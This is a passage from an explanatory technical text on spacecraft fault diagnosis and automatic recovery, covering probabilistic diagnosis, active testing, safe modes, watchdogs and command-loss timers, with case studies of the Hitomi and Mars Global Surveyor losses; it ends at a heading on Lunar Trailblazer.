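Each final probability is the product in that row divided by the sum of all three products. After the alarm, a shorted cell is about 165 times as likely as before, but its probability is still under 2 percent.

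Suppose the battery's temperature sensor also reads hot, which happens in 90 percent of cases with a shorted cell, 2 percent with the panels off the Sun and 1 percent with no fault. The probability of a shorted cell then rises to 57 percent, assuming that errors in the two sensors are independent for any given cause. If a dip in the supply voltage disturbs both sensors, so that half of the false voltage alarms come with a false hot reading, the probability is only about 3 percent.

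The VeriFIM study (2010–2011) built a diagnosis program of this kind called ARPHA. Reliability engineers are used to fault trees, diagrams that show which combinations of component failures cause a system to fail. The engineers draw an extended fault tree, and software on the ground converts it into a network whose variables change over time (Codetta Raiteri and Portinale, 2010, *ARPHA*).

The example is the battery of a Mars rover, which supplies no power if it is damaged or flat. Heat, cold or a mechanical shock can damage it, and drilling makes a damaging shock 20 percent more likely. The charge can be "OK", "reduced" or "flat". The model also allows for sensor errors, with the temperature reading correct 95 percent of the time and the charge reading correct 99 percent of the time. ARPHA uses the model to estimate the present state, predict later states, and compare what would happen in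 normal, energy-saving and stopped modes.

Codetta Raiteri and Portinale (2012), in *Evaluation of anomaly and failure scenarios involving an exploration rover*, tested ARPHA with a rover simulator on four power-supply scenarios. They also ran it on a LEON3, a processor used in spacecraft, and considered it fast enough for the computers then available on board. The speed result does not show that the model's probabilities are right. Engineers have to estimate many of them because they have seen so few of the failures.

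### Testing to tell faults apart

Sometimes two causes produce the same readings, so no calculation can tell them apart. For example, a worn battery and a healthy but half-empty one may both sit at 28 volts under a steady load. In active diagnosis, the spacecraft takes a small action to expose the difference, such as switching on a heater that draws 5 amperes. The healthy battery, with an internal resistance of 0.05 ohms, would drop by 0.25 volts, while the worn one, with 0.15 ohms, would drop by 0.75 volts.

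Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025), in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, give a measure of how useful such a test is. For a single measurement, it amounts to:

Separation = (difference between the predicted readings)² / variance of the prediction error

If the typical error is 0.1 volts, the heater test gives a separation of 0.5² / 0.1² = 25. Without the test, the separation is zero, and waiting longer will not help distinguish the faults. To cover several faults, the definition averages the separation over a period and takes the value for the alternative that is hardest to tell from the true fault.

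Repeating a test does not always make a diagnosis more certain. *Weak Adaptive Submodularity and Group-Based Active Diagnosis with Applications to State Estimation* (2017) considers aircraft power systems in which a broken sensor always gives the same reading, or always the opposite of the true one. Repeating a test would only reproduce the sensor's error, so the software has to choose tests that involve other sensors.

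Tests also take time and interrupt normal work. *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (2019) recommends them when the repair can wait, for instance after a fault in a satellite's camera or other payload. If the battery is draining quickly, the spacecraft may have to protect itself before it looks for the cause. The company Stottler Henke describes this order for its MAESTRO software in *Autonomous Spacecraft Subsystem Fault Detection, Isolation, Diagnosis, and Recovery* (2022). But acting first can hide the cause. If the software switches off every non-essential load at once, the drain stops, and the software then has to switch the loads on again one at a time to find which one was responsible.

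### Testing without causing a collision

The heater test uses a little charge, but firing a thruster near another object could cause a crash. James Ragan and colleagues at Caltech developed a planner called s-FEAST for this situation. They described it in 2024 in the journal *Science Robotics*, in a paper titled *Online tree-based planning for active spacecraft fault estimation and collision avoidance*. The details below come from Ragan's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Planning for an Uncertain Future*.

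The planner starts from a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible fault and, for each fault, estimates the spacecraft's position and motion. Faults and motion are estimated together because an unexpected position may mean a failed thruster or a faulty position sensor. In the experiments, the planner considered 40 possible faults.

It then searches a tree of possible futures. It picks a test action, simulates a reading that might follow, updates the belief state and repeats this for several steps. Futures that leave less doubt about the fault score higher. To decide which action to explore next, it takes the one with the highest value of

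average score so far + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to this point in the tree, n is the number of times it has tried the action there, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions it has rarely tried. The search can stop at any moment and return the best action found so far.

Each simulated step must also pass a safety check. The planner draws 100 possible positions from the belief state and measures how far each is from the nearest obstacle, counting positions inside an obstacle as negative. From the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these distances, Chebyshev's inequality gives a limit that holds for any shape of distribution:

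P(collision) ≤ σ² / μ²

The full formula adds a small correction for the limited sample. With a mean distance of 4 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre, the limit is about 6 percent, which is below the 10 percent maximum used in the experiments, so the step passes. With a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, the limit is 14 percent and the step fails. If the distances followed a normal distribution, the true risk in the second case would be about 0.4 percent, so the check can reject actions that are quite safe.

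A step that fails scores zero, and in a four-step plan each step that passes scores between 0.8 and 1. A plan with only safe steps therefore scores at least 3.2, while a plan with one unsafe step scores at most 3, no matter how much it would reveal about the fault.

The team tested s-FEAST on a robot that floats on air bearings over a very flat floor. Both thrusters it needed for braking had failed, and it was drifting towards a model comet. With 0.78 seconds of computing per decision, the planner could simulate about 85 futures. It turned the robot, identified the fault and avoided the comet. A version that sought information but had no safety check crashed into the comet.

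In simulations of the same situation, with 1,000 trials per method, the following shares of runs stayed safe to the end.

| Method | Braking thrusters dead | Braking thrusters at 20%, forward thrusters stuck on at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| s-FEAST, 200 futures | 77.8% | 84.9% |
| s-FEAST, 80 futures | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| Control barrier function | 39.7% | 3.6% |
| Sequential convex programming | 35.4% | 0.1% |
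| Best next test only | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Random actions | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The control barrier function checks the safety of the next step, and sequential convex programming plans a safe path several steps ahead. Both assume the most likely fault is the true one, and neither runs tests. The planner clearly beat them, but with about as much search as the robot could do, it still failed in more than a third of the runs with dead thrusters. The 10 percent maximum applies to each step separately, so the risk over a whole run can be higher. Ragan reports that results kept improving up to 2,000 simulated futures, and his thesis proposes a faster way to store and search the tree.

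The larger limitation is that the true fault was always one of the 40 on the list. Ragan acknowledges that engineers must list the faults in advance, and that the robot needed calibration for leftover friction before it worked reliably. He intends the planner for emergencies that unfold over minutes. If only seconds remain, he suggests switching to a backup system.

Kong and colleagues handle unlisted faults by rejecting every listed fault that fits the readings too poorly. They tested this on a simulated pair of water tanks, with an unlisted fault in a fifth of the trials. The method gave a wrong answer in about 20 percent of trials without the rejection step and a related safeguard, but when it used both, along with test actions, errors fell almost to zero as it gathered more data. On a simulated Mars satellite with weakened steering, diagnosis without test actions failed more than 45 percent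 of the time, even with long records, and test actions greatly reduced the failures. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis* (2025) applies a similar tree search to faults in perception systems.

### Predicting how long a part will last

Diagnosis can show that a battery is worn now, but the battery may still work well for years. To forecast when it will fail, engineers need an indicator of wear, a model of how that indicator changes, and a threshold below which the battery no longer does its job. The "remaining useful life", as Okolo calls it, is the time until the indicator reaches that threshold.

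For a battery, the indicator can be its capacity. Suppose the capacity has fallen from 200 to 170 watt-hours and is now falling by 10 a year, and the battery needs at least 140 to power the satellite while it passes through the Earth's shadow.

Remaining life = (170 − 140) / 10 = 3 years

Neither number is exact. If the true capacity is between 165 and 175 watt-hours and the loss is between 6 and 15 a year, the remaining life is anywhere from 1.7 to 5.8 years. The range is lopsided because a slow loss extends the forecast more than a fast loss shortens it. The forecast also assumes steady wear, but lithium-ion cells often lose capacity faster near the end of their life. If operators start using the camera twice as often, the old rate no longer applies. Such forecasts work best for gradual wear, since a sudden failure shows no trend beforehand.

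There is little evidence from space, and most of it concerns shorter forecasts. Okolo reports that NASA predicted when the batteries would run out on Exploration Flight Test 1, the first flight of the Orion capsule, and used that prediction to compute the probability of mission success. Her other examples are an electric aircraft, whose pilot needs two minutes' warning to land, and a test rover that changes its route if the battery won't last. Operators can check forecasts like these within hours, but they would need three years to check a forecast that a battery will last three more years.

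Failure data are scarce because many satellites are built in small numbers and operators retire some while their batteries still work. These retirements show only a minimum battery life. When a part does fail, operators usually cannot recover it to confirm the cause. Forecasts are also hard to check once operators act on them. If they reduce the load because software predicts a battery failure, and the battery then survives, they cannot tell whether the action saved it or the forecast was wrong. Ground tests can wear batteries out faster, but they may not reproduce the temperatures and radiation of a particular orbit.

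### Acting on a wrong forecast

ARPHA may act on a system that is still in a normal state because it predicts trouble later, which Portinale calls "preventive recovery". This gives a satellite more time to respond, but a wrong prediction can interrupt a healthy mission.

Suppose the example battery held 180 watt-hours last year and holds 170 now. This month it is colder than usual, which temporarily lowers its voltage under load. If the software does not correct for temperature, it may estimate the capacity at 150. The loss then appears to be 30 watt-hours a year instead of 10, and the forecast time until capacity reaches 140 watt-hours falls from three years to (150 − 140) / 30 years, or four months. A rule that shuts down the camera when less than six months remain would end the satellite's observations unnecessarily.

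If the rule instead used a one-time switch to disconnect the battery and connect the spare, the satellite would permanently lose a battery with three good years left.

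## Choosing and carrying out a response

When a monitor fires, the spacecraft usually looks up its response in a table that engineers filled in before launch. *The Challenges of the FDIR Design in Hera Spacecraft* (Di Crescenzio, 2024) describes such a table on Hera, an ESA spacecraft launched in 2024 to study the asteroid pair Didymos and Dimorphos. The table gives each alarm one command or a stored sequence of commands. The lookup is simple, and most of the design work goes into deciding what the spacecraft should try next if the first response fails.

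### Levels of response

Most spacecraft try the mildest remedy first. The table *FDIR hierarchy* in a 2021 *Astronomy & Astrophysics* paper lists five levels of fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) for ESA's Solar Orbiter.

| Level | What reacts | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The faulty unit itself | Corrects the problem internally |
| 2 | Central software | Reconfigures a subsystem or switches to a spare unit |
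| 3 | Central software, through a separate reconfiguration module | The module reboots the processor, or switches to the spare processor and starts survival mode |
| 4 | Reconfiguration module, after a hardware alarm | Switches to the spare processor and starts survival mode |
| 5 | The ground | Runs recovery procedures and resumes normal work |

Survival mode is Solar Orbiter's most basic safe mode. The reconfiguration module is separate hardware, so it can replace the processor even if the central software has frozen. Many spacecraft also have subsystem software that checks its own equipment. On Hera, the attitude software can detect failures, but only the central software may carry out a recovery.

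A level 1 correction may not interrupt the mission, while a level 4 correction stops all observations. The response also depends on how soon the fault becomes critical. *FDIR variability and impacts on avionics* (Busseuil and Provost-Grellier, 2011), a paper from the manufacturer Thales Alenia Space, gives the rule for the Meteosat Second Generation weather satellites. In normal operations, a unit's own hardware handles faults that become critical within 5 seconds, software handles those that take between 5 seconds and 24 hours, and ground control handles the rest.

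Some faults need a response within seconds, such as a thruster that sticks open. If the thruster pushes with 10 newtons, one metre from the centre of mass of a spacecraft with a moment of inertia of 1,000 kg·m², the spacecraft turns 6.5 degrees in less than five seconds. Solar Orbiter's designers allow no more tilt than that near the Sun, because sunlight reaching past the heat shield could damage the spacecraft.

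### Following one fault upward

A star tracker is a camera that works out the spacecraft's attitude from the pattern of stars in its view. If it stops sending data, the spacecraft can wait before responding because it can track its attitude for a while with its gyroscopes, which measure rotation. The following invented settings are for a satellite that reads its star tracker once a second.

| Time since last reading | Action | Stored state afterwards |
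|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Request the data again | One retry used |
| 10 seconds | Switch tracker A off and on, then wait 60 seconds | Tracker A suspect |
| 70 seconds | Switch to tracker B, then wait 60 seconds | Tracker A failed |
| 130 seconds | Enter safe mode | Both trackers failed |

If the gyroscopes drift by 0.1 degrees an hour, the attitude error after 130 seconds is less than 0.004 degrees, so retrying does almost no harm. These settings may even trigger safe mode too soon. A solar flare can blind both trackers at once, and if the software counts invalid readings as missing ones, a healthy satellite enters safe mode in just over two minutes. Solar Orbiter can maintain fine pointing for up to 24 hours without a star tracker, a capability intended partly for solar flares.

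At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the waiting time in a repeated-exceedance filter may also give equipment time to finish starting up or let another monitor react first, according to Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*. For instance, if the data line that connects all the sensors fails, the monitor for that line should act before the software marks a healthy star tracker as failed.

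The stored state must survive a reboot, or the restarted software will try the broken tracker again. Solar Orbiter keeps a record of each unit's status and health, which the central software reads whenever it starts. A unit's recorded health can drop in steps, so the software can try several remedies before it stops using the unit. The software on Thales Alenia Space's telecommunications satellites stores how far the response has escalated and uses a stronger remedy if it detects the same fault again.

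As a further safeguard against false alarms, a Hera monitor that has fired cannot fire again until the ground resets it or the spacecraft has entered safe mode. A badly tuned monitor can therefore cause only one unnecessary switch to the spare, which then keeps working. Di Crescenzio argues that two real failures of the same equipment are unlikely within a week, roughly the time between ground contacts during the cruise. If the spare does fail, higher-level monitors have to detect the effects and trigger safe mode.

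### Inside safe mode

According to Morgan, the usual safe-mode response on JPL spacecraft switches off all non-essential equipment, turns the spacecraft to a thermally safe attitude, selects a low-gain antenna and stops the current command sequence. A low-gain antenna has a wide beam, so it works without precise pointing, but it carries little data. Stopping the sequence matters because its commands were written for a healthy spacecraft, and one of them might turn the solar panels away from the Sun. Solar Orbiter switches off its science instruments but keeps its data memory on, which helps operators investigate the failure.

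To find the Sun, the spacecraft typically measures its rotation with gyroscopes and stops it with thrusters. It then turns slowly until a Sun sensor detects light. A coarse Sun sensor can be a small solar cell whose current varies with the cosine of the angle between the Sun and the direction the cell faces, so half the maximum current means the Sun is 60 degrees from that direction. One cell measures only the size of this angle and not which way the Sun lies, so satellites carry several cells facing different ways. In the Earth's shadow, the cells detect nothing and the satellite has to run on battery power until it returns to sunlight.

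Low-orbit satellites can do much of their attitude control in safe mode without propellant. In this mode, Sentinel-3, a European Earth observation satellite, uses Sun sensors, a magnetometer, two reaction wheels and magnetic rods that push against the Earth's magnetic field. If a failure occurs in safe mode, the satellite enters safe mode again with the other pair of wheels.

Pointing at the Sun does not fully determine a spacecraft's attitude, because the spacecraft can still be at any angle around the line to the Sun. A deep-space probe may therefore be unable to locate the Earth. If Solar Orbiter cannot recover its full attitude, it sets its medium-gain antenna to the expected angle between the Sun and the Earth and rotates around the Sun line at 0.03875 degrees per second, so the antenna beam sweeps across the Earth about once every 2.6 hours. This works only if the stored angle is roughly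 right, so even the simplest mode depends on some stored settings.

Operators on the ground normally end safe mode by downloading the telemetry, looking for the cause, correcting the settings and restarting the instruments, which can take days. The requirements for the Meteosat Third Generation satellites limited unplanned outages to less than 1 percent of the year, or about 88 hours. At the 48 hours per recovery assumed in the requirements, two safe modes in a year would exceed that limit.

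Some designs let the satellite leave safe mode by itself. In *AOCS/GNC Autonomy and FDIR*, Bergner, Falcoz and colleagues (2019), of Airbus, give an example of such a rule:

1. If the attitude error stays below 3 degrees and the rotation error below 0.1 degrees per second for 100 seconds, switch on the star trackers and satellite navigation receivers.
2. If both have worked properly for 3 minutes, return to normal mode and switch off the safe-mode equipment.

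The rule checks whether the satellite is stable, but not whether the original fault is gone. If the fault is in the normal-mode software, the satellite may soon return to safe mode.

Satellites often enter safe mode when no part has failed. Busseuil and Provost-Grellier report that operator errors caused all but one of the safe modes on their company's Spacebus telecommunications satellites. The ocean satellite Jason-1 entered safe mode six times in almost ten years, for reasons that included failed units, brief electrical disturbances from radiation and mistakes on the ground.

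### Watchdogs and restarts

A frozen computer cannot run its own monitors, so spacecraft carry a watchdog timer, a hardware counter that the software must keep resetting. For example, the software might reset a ten-second counter once a second. If the software freezes, the counter runs out and the hardware restarts the computer. But a watchdog only checks that the software still reaches the instruction that resets the counter, so it will not restart a program that computes the wrong attitude but resets the counter on time.

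One restart may not be enough. Bergner and colleagues describe a sequence of responses for Earth-orbiting satellites, in which each further failure triggers the response in the next row.

| Restart | Processor | Other equipment | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Set 1 | Normal |
| 2 | B | Set 2 | Normal |
| 3 | B | Set 2 | Safe |
| 4 | A | Set 1 | Safe |
| 5 | B | Last-chance set | Safe |

The first restart keeps the same hardware and may clear a temporary error, such as a memory bit flipped by radiation. The second replaces the processor and all the other platform units together, so the software doesn't need to identify which one failed. This keeps the design simple but takes healthy units out of use. For some failures, the satellite can skip the early steps. A deeply discharged battery, for example, leads directly to safe mode.

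The last-chance set is a minimal configuration that operators know in advance. Solar Orbiter's version mostly uses the spare units and ignores nearly all stored settings in case one of them caused the problem. It also disables further automatic responses, so the configuration stays the same until ground operators take over.

### When no command arrives

A command-loss timer counts down from the last command received and, if it runs out, starts the kind of recovery that ECSS requires after a long silence. On NASA's Saturn probe Cassini, the countdown lasted several days. When it ran out, the spacecraft entered safe mode and waited 15 hours for a command. It then switched one part of the radio system after another, pausing five to seven hours between steps, and finally changed computers. Operators needed the pauses to try each new configuration because a signal took more than an hour to travel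 one way. If nothing worked, the sequence started again.

Hera has three time limits. After the first, it switches to the spare transponder, which receives and sends radio signals. Later steps include entering safe mode and changing computers, in case the old one cannot decode commands, and switching to the low-gain antenna.

Silence is weak evidence of a fault on board, as the earlier example of a failed ground station showed. The Sun can also cause silence. In *STEREO Superior Solar Conjunction Mission Phase*, Ossing, Wilson and colleagues describe how this affected NASA's STEREO mission, two spacecraft that watch the Sun from different sides. Each has a hardware timer that resets the whole spacecraft after 72.332 hours without a command. The designers chose that time for the first weeks after launch, when the spacecraft might have needed a manoeuvre every few days to avoid hitting the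 Earth. Nobody can change or disable the timer in flight.

Eight years later, the spacecraft were about to pass behind the Sun, and the team planned to send no commands to STEREO Ahead for 105 days. The timer would therefore reset a healthy spacecraft 35 times. Each reset switched off the star tracker, and the gyroscopes that safe mode relied on were wearing out. The team could not alter the hardware's reset sequence, so they changed the commands that the software ran after each restart. STEREO Ahead survived all 35 resets, but the team had already lost contact with its twin, STEREO Behind, in October 2014, minutes after the timer reset it during a test of the new set-up.

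An adjustable timer avoids this problem, because operators can lengthen it before a planned silence. But they have to shorten it afterwards, or the satellite may not respond to a real radio failure for months.

### Stopping or carrying on

During a long cruise, a fail-safe response usually does little harm because the spacecraft stays on its path while it waits, and ground controllers can resume its work a few days later. A fail-safe response is also acceptable on some Earth observation missions. On satellites built on the Proteus platform, such as Jason-1, the software detects and isolates faults but leaves recovery to ground controllers. The Sentinel satellites, however, supply regular data services, and they are required not to enter safe mode because of any single failure.

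During orbit insertion, a spacecraft has to fire its engine at a particular time to slow down. If it stops to point its panels at the Sun, it may fly past the planet. According to JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), the main purpose of automatic fault protection is to reach a safe state in which the spacecraft can receive commands, except during critical events such as orbit insertion. Morgan adds that completing the event then takes priority over the spacecraft's safety.

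Engineers have dealt with this in several ways:

- **Switching monitors off.** Mars Express, ESA's first Mars orbiter, did this for its insertion. No false alarm could interrupt the burn, but the spacecraft was more vulnerable to real hardware failures.
- **Keeping a second computer ready.** The design for ESA's ExoMars orbiter, as Busseuil and Provost-Grellier describe it, ruled out safe mode during insertion and required a spare computer to regain control within 10 seconds.
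- **Resuming after safe mode.** Airbus chose this as the baseline for JUICE, ESA's mission to Jupiter. The spacecraft stabilises itself, then resumes the burn after about 10 minutes from a backup plan in permanent memory.

For JUICE, Bergner and colleagues judged the third approach the simplest and most robust against all types of failure. The ground uploads the burn direction beforehand, so safe mode can turn the spacecraft that way without first searching for the Sun. Interrupting the burn uses some extra propellant, and the team reduces this extra use by planning the normal burn slightly less efficiently.

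A Mars lander reaches the surface about seven minutes after it enters the atmosphere, so if equipment fails during descent, the lander has to switch to working equipment within seconds or continue with what it has.

### Avoiding a collision

Safe mode can be dangerous near another object because it controls which way the spacecraft points but not where it is going. A spacecraft can drift into an asteroid while still facing the Sun. If a severe failure occurs when Hera is close to the asteroids, it therefore makes an avoidance manoeuvre out of the region where their gravity dominates, instead of entering safe mode. Flags in protected memory determine which of the two responses applies.

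Two spacecraft flying together have the same problem. ESA's Proba-3 mission is a pair of spacecraft that fly about 150 metres apart. ESA's *Proba-3* (2024) notes that such a distance would normally trigger an avoidance manoeuvre. In 2025 the pair held formation for several hours without control from the ground. If one of them stopped correcting its position and drifted towards the other at a steady 1 centimetre per second, they would collide in a little over four hours, or in 25 minutes at 10 centimetres per second.

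The pair also need to agree on who moves. If both react to the same alarm by accelerating equally in the same direction, the distance between them keeps shrinking as before. In *Towards the standardization of FDIR in Europe*, a set of slides on ESA's handbook for fault detection and recovery, Rosa, Radu and Girouart (2024) conclude from Proba-3's design that one spacecraft should start the manoeuvre and the other should act only as a backup. They also say that, for such missions, these functions should not need a direct radio link between the spacecraft. The backup may therefore have to judge from its own measurements whether its partner has moved, and it must wait long enough to see the result while leaving itself time to escape.

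An avoidance manoeuvre must also leave the spacecraft in a safe orbit. *Relative mission analysis for PROBA-3* (Peters and Escorial, 2014) covers these manoeuvres together with safe orbits for the mission's two spacecraft and the return to normal flight. It focuses on safety and on the required changes in speed, which determine how much propellant the spacecraft use.

The Earth Return Orbiter, designed to collect a container of Martian samples in orbit around Mars, works differently. Rosa and colleagues report that its first computer detects failures, while its second is preferred for carrying out the avoidance manoeuvre because this is faster in some situations. Restarting a failed computer could use up the time left before a collision.

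### How response logic can fail

Two responses can conflict. A low-voltage response might switch off the heaters to save power while a low-temperature response switches them back on. Giving one program control of all recoveries, as on Hera, helps prevent this. JPL's designs assume that only one fault occurs at a time and treat alarms during a response as symptoms of the original fault. This makes the spacecraft's behaviour predictable, but it may not respond to a second, unrelated fault until the first response has finished.

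Endless resets are another danger. If a computer took 60 seconds to start and a monitor with a wrong limit ordered another restart 20 seconds later, the computer would restart 1,080 times a day, and ground controllers would have only 20 seconds at a time to send a correction. JPL's responses therefore disable themselves after their final step, except for the command-loss response, which has to continue until a command arrives. NASA's *Fault Management Peer Review* (2013) for the Solar Probe Plus mission lists "processor overcycling", presumably a computer restarting too often, among the triggers for safe mode. Both remedies require a count of past restarts that is not erased by a restart.

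But stored information can be out of date. If Hera's flag for "close to the asteroids" stayed set after the spacecraft had left them, a later fault could make it burn propellant unnecessarily. If the flag were missing during a close approach, the spacecraft might enter safe mode and drift towards an asteroid. Corrections can also be lost when the software is updated. Hera's operators can change a monitor's limit by command, but later software versions keep the change only if engineers also correct the main database.

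Restoring the original settings isn't always safer, since they may no longer suit an ageing spacecraft. At launch, STEREO's software allowed automatic thruster firings to last up to seven minutes when slowing the reaction wheels. The limit was the same eight years later, although ground-commanded firings took only three to four minutes. After losing contact with STEREO Behind, the team cut the limit to 95 seconds on the remaining spacecraft.

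Finally, a last-resort response may share a fault with the system it replaces. A spare computer running the same program will produce the same error given the same data. For this reason, the Sentinel requirements specify different attitude sensors and actuators for safe mode than for normal Earth pointing. Sentinel-1 also has an "ultimate" safe mode with its own hardware module, extra thrusters and separate sensors.

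Busseuil and Provost-Grellier warn against too much separation. Equipment that works only in emergencies gets less testing, and a separate safe mode may need fault protection of its own. They report no problems in safe mode on their company's satellites, which did not use separate equipment and software for it. That record is reassuring about the faults that have occurred, but it is weak evidence about rare faults that affect both normal and safe mode.

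In *Using a Star-Tracker in Degraded Modes*, Airbus engineers Lagadec, de Aguiar and Rudolph make a similar case for using star trackers in safe mode, arguing that the trackers have no simple failure in which they label a wrong attitude as valid. ESA's *Safeguarding Safe Mode with Star Trackers* reports that star trackers also determined attitude in tests that combined fast rotation with high radiation. A tracker that provides no attitude is still a problem, though. STEREO's older star trackers were slow to lock onto the stars after several resets, and the spacecraft had to switch on their worn gyroscopes in the meantime. Bergner and colleagues therefore planned a simple backup that can find the Sun without a star tracker.

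## Spacecraft harmed by their own automatic responses

Japan's X-ray telescope Hitomi carried Sun sensors that did not depend on a star tracker, but its software did not use them to check whether the satellite was pointing correctly. In March 2016, Hitomi slowly turned its solar panels away from the Sun for almost six hours before it entered safe mode. Safe mode then spun the satellite until it broke apart.

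NASA lost two spacecraft in similar ways, Mars Global Surveyor in 2006 and Lunar Trailblazer in 2025. In 2026, ESA lost contact with one of the two Proba-3 spacecraft for a month. As far as investigators could tell, none of the four cases began with a broken part. In the three losses, the software responded to a failure that had not happened and then used stored settings that people had got wrong.

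### Hitomi's false rotation

Hitomi measured its rotation with gyroscopes, whose readings contain a small steady error called a bias. A bias of 0.01 degrees per second puts the computed attitude off by a tenth of a degree after ten seconds, so the software estimated the bias by comparing the gyroscopes with a star tracker, and subtracted it. According to JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), the Japanese space agency's account of the loss, the software restarted this estimate after each turn to a new target. The software's settings let the estimate settle quickly so that observations could begin sooner, but they also made it jump at first. Star tracker readings then brought it down again, as they had on earlier turns.

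On 26 March, Hitomi finished turning towards a distant galaxy at about 03:22 Japanese time. At about 04:10, its star tracker began to deliver readings and the software restarted its bias estimate, which jumped. The tracker dropped out again before the jump had been corrected, so the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees an hour. The tracker probably had too few bright stars to work with. One of its thresholds was still set to the default value, and JAXA had planned to tune it after 26 March.

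The satellite was almost still, but the software now computed that it was turning at about 22 degrees an hour. It commanded the reaction wheels to stop this supposed rotation, and the wheels set the satellite turning at about that rate.

The star tracker returned at about 04:14 with correct readings, but the software discarded them. It was designed to ignore the tracker whenever the reported attitude differed from the software's own estimate by more than 1 degree. At 21.7 degrees an hour, the error passes 1 degree in less than three minutes, and the tracker had been unavailable for about four. The error then kept growing. The designers included this rule because star trackers sometimes give noisy readings and gyroscopes stay accurate for a while without them. But the rule had no time limit, and the designers expected people on the ground to resolve longer disagreements.

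The project had decided against three automatic checks that could have caught the problem:

- **Missed star tracker updates.** Reviewers discussed using these to trigger safe mode, but the project and its contractors decided that the ground could handle them. The satellite sent down a running count of missed updates. JAXA found that nobody had properly told the operators what to do about it.
- **The Sun sensors' measured angle.** These sensors measured accurately over a range of only 20 degrees, while Hitomi could point up to 30 degrees from its ideal Sun angle in normal work. A check based on them might have stopped observations on a healthy satellite.
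- **The Sun leaving the sensors' view altogether.** This would have happened beyond 41 degrees.

The safe-mode check used a Sun angle that the software computed from its own attitude estimate, so it could not detect an error in that estimate. When the estimate was wrong, the computed angle stayed normal while the real one grew to about 123 degrees.

### How the thrusters made it worse

Safe mode eventually started for a different reason. Magnetic rods normally slow the reaction wheels, but the software calculated the rods' torque from the wrong attitude, so the wheels kept gaining momentum. Their momentum was 112 newton-metre-seconds at the last contact, close to the limit of 120. When it passed the limit, the software treated the wheels as faulty and switched to a safe mode that steers with thrusters.

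The thruster settings were wrong. Operators had loaded them on 28 February, after Hitomi extended a long boom that changed its mass properties. The settings form a table that converts a desired torque into opening times for four thrusters. One software tool produced the numbers, some of them negative, and an operator had to type them into a second tool as positive numbers. The operator, who worked for a support company, left the minus signs in. He or she had used both tools before but had never done this job, and no manual existed.

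JAXA illustrates the effect with simplified numbers. In its example, the software commands a turn in the negative direction about one axis of the satellite, which requires thrusters 2 and 4.

| Thruster | Correct opening time | With the wrong signs | After the fuel-saving step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | −100 | 0 |

The fuel-saving step subtracts the smallest of the four times from all of them. With correct settings, the smallest time is zero, so nothing changes. With the wrong signs, it is −100, and subtracting it opens thrusters 1 and 3, which turn the satellite the opposite way. So once Hitomi was spinning in the positive direction, every attempt to brake made it spin faster.

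JAXA estimates that the thruster mode began between 10:06 and 10:10 and that the satellite broke up at about 10:37. The solar panels would snap at their bases if the satellite spun at about 150 degrees per second, or one turn every 2.4 seconds. Parts of this account rest on simulations, because Hitomi was out of contact at the decisive moments and JAXA could not play back its data recorder.

Stations in Spain and Australia received telemetry at 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52 that showed an abnormal attitude and, in daylight, low power. But since 17 March, JAXA had used these stations only to measure the satellite's distance, and nobody was watching the telemetry. Someone who had noticed the problem at 05:49 would have had more than four hours to step in before the thrusters fired. Acting would still have been awkward, since JAXA normally sent commands only from its station at Uchinoura in Japan,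 and the satellite was not due to pass over it again until the evening.

A working Sun sensor check would not have required human intervention. Hitomi also had a milder safe mode that used reaction wheels to control its attitude. According to JAXA, a check that triggered at 30 degrees would have started this mode, switched to the spare attitude computer and cleared the false bias without firing a thruster.

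JAXA attributes the loss to the way it ran the project. The requirements for attitude control described good observing conditions in detail but had little on safety, and the project manager was also responsible for the scientific results. One operator asked another to run a simulation but did not explain that it had to verify the new thruster settings. Nobody checked the results, and neither JAXA nor the company had defined a step that required a check.

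### Mars Global Surveyor's hot battery

An attempt to fix a harmless mismatch introduced the error that led to the loss of Mars Global Surveyor. The spacecraft was on its fourth mission extension. Each of its two redundant control systems stored an angle for pointing the main antenna in an emergency. In September 2005, operators updated the two copies at different times and entered the angle with slightly different precision. The difference had no practical effect, but the team noticed it in a later memory readout and decided to make the copies match.

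According to NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the review board's preliminary report, the MGS team sent a correction to the wrong memory addresses in June 2006. The upload disabled the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupted the emergency antenna angle, but neither error had any effect for five months.

On 2 November, ground controllers sent a routine command to turn the panels away from the Sun for temperature control. Without its limit, one panel drove against its mechanical stop. The fault protection software treated this as a jammed joint, switched to spare drive electronics and put the spacecraft into contingency mode, a form of safe mode. The spacecraft's orientation in that mode exposed one of its two batteries to direct sunlight, and the battery overheated.

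The power software then stopped charging the hot battery. Overcharging turns surplus current into heat, so a high temperature is a reasonable sign of overcharging, but only if nothing else is heating the battery. The software treated overcharging as the only possible cause and cut the charge short on every orbit, although the battery needed more charge. The other battery could not carry the full load alone, and both were probably flat within 12 hours.

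Because of the corrupted antenna angle, the ground team saw none of this. During a 13-minute contact on 2 November, the spacecraft had reported many alarms, but it had also reported that the panel was moving freely on the spare electronics, and nothing suggested immediate danger. At the next contact, about two hours later, the antenna pointed away from the Earth and the main receivers picked up no signal. Separate radio science equipment recorded a faint signal within hours of the first alarms, but the team discovered the recording only during the following week, when the batteries were almost certainly dead.

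The operators had little chance on the day itself. They called in the right engineers at once and sent repeated commands without success. They had a better chance during the previous five months, when another memory readout like the one that had revealed the harmless mismatch could have exposed the harmful one.

The NASA board found that the team had followed its procedures but that these were not good enough to catch such an error. It also blamed the spacecraft's design. NASA's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss* adds that the programmed safety response did not check whether the new attitude was thermally safe. The mission had cut staff as it aged. The board found no direct evidence that this caused the loss, but it considered such cuts an added risk. Its proposed remedies included closer review of unusual changes to stored data before upload.

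### Lunar Trailblazer's repeated resets

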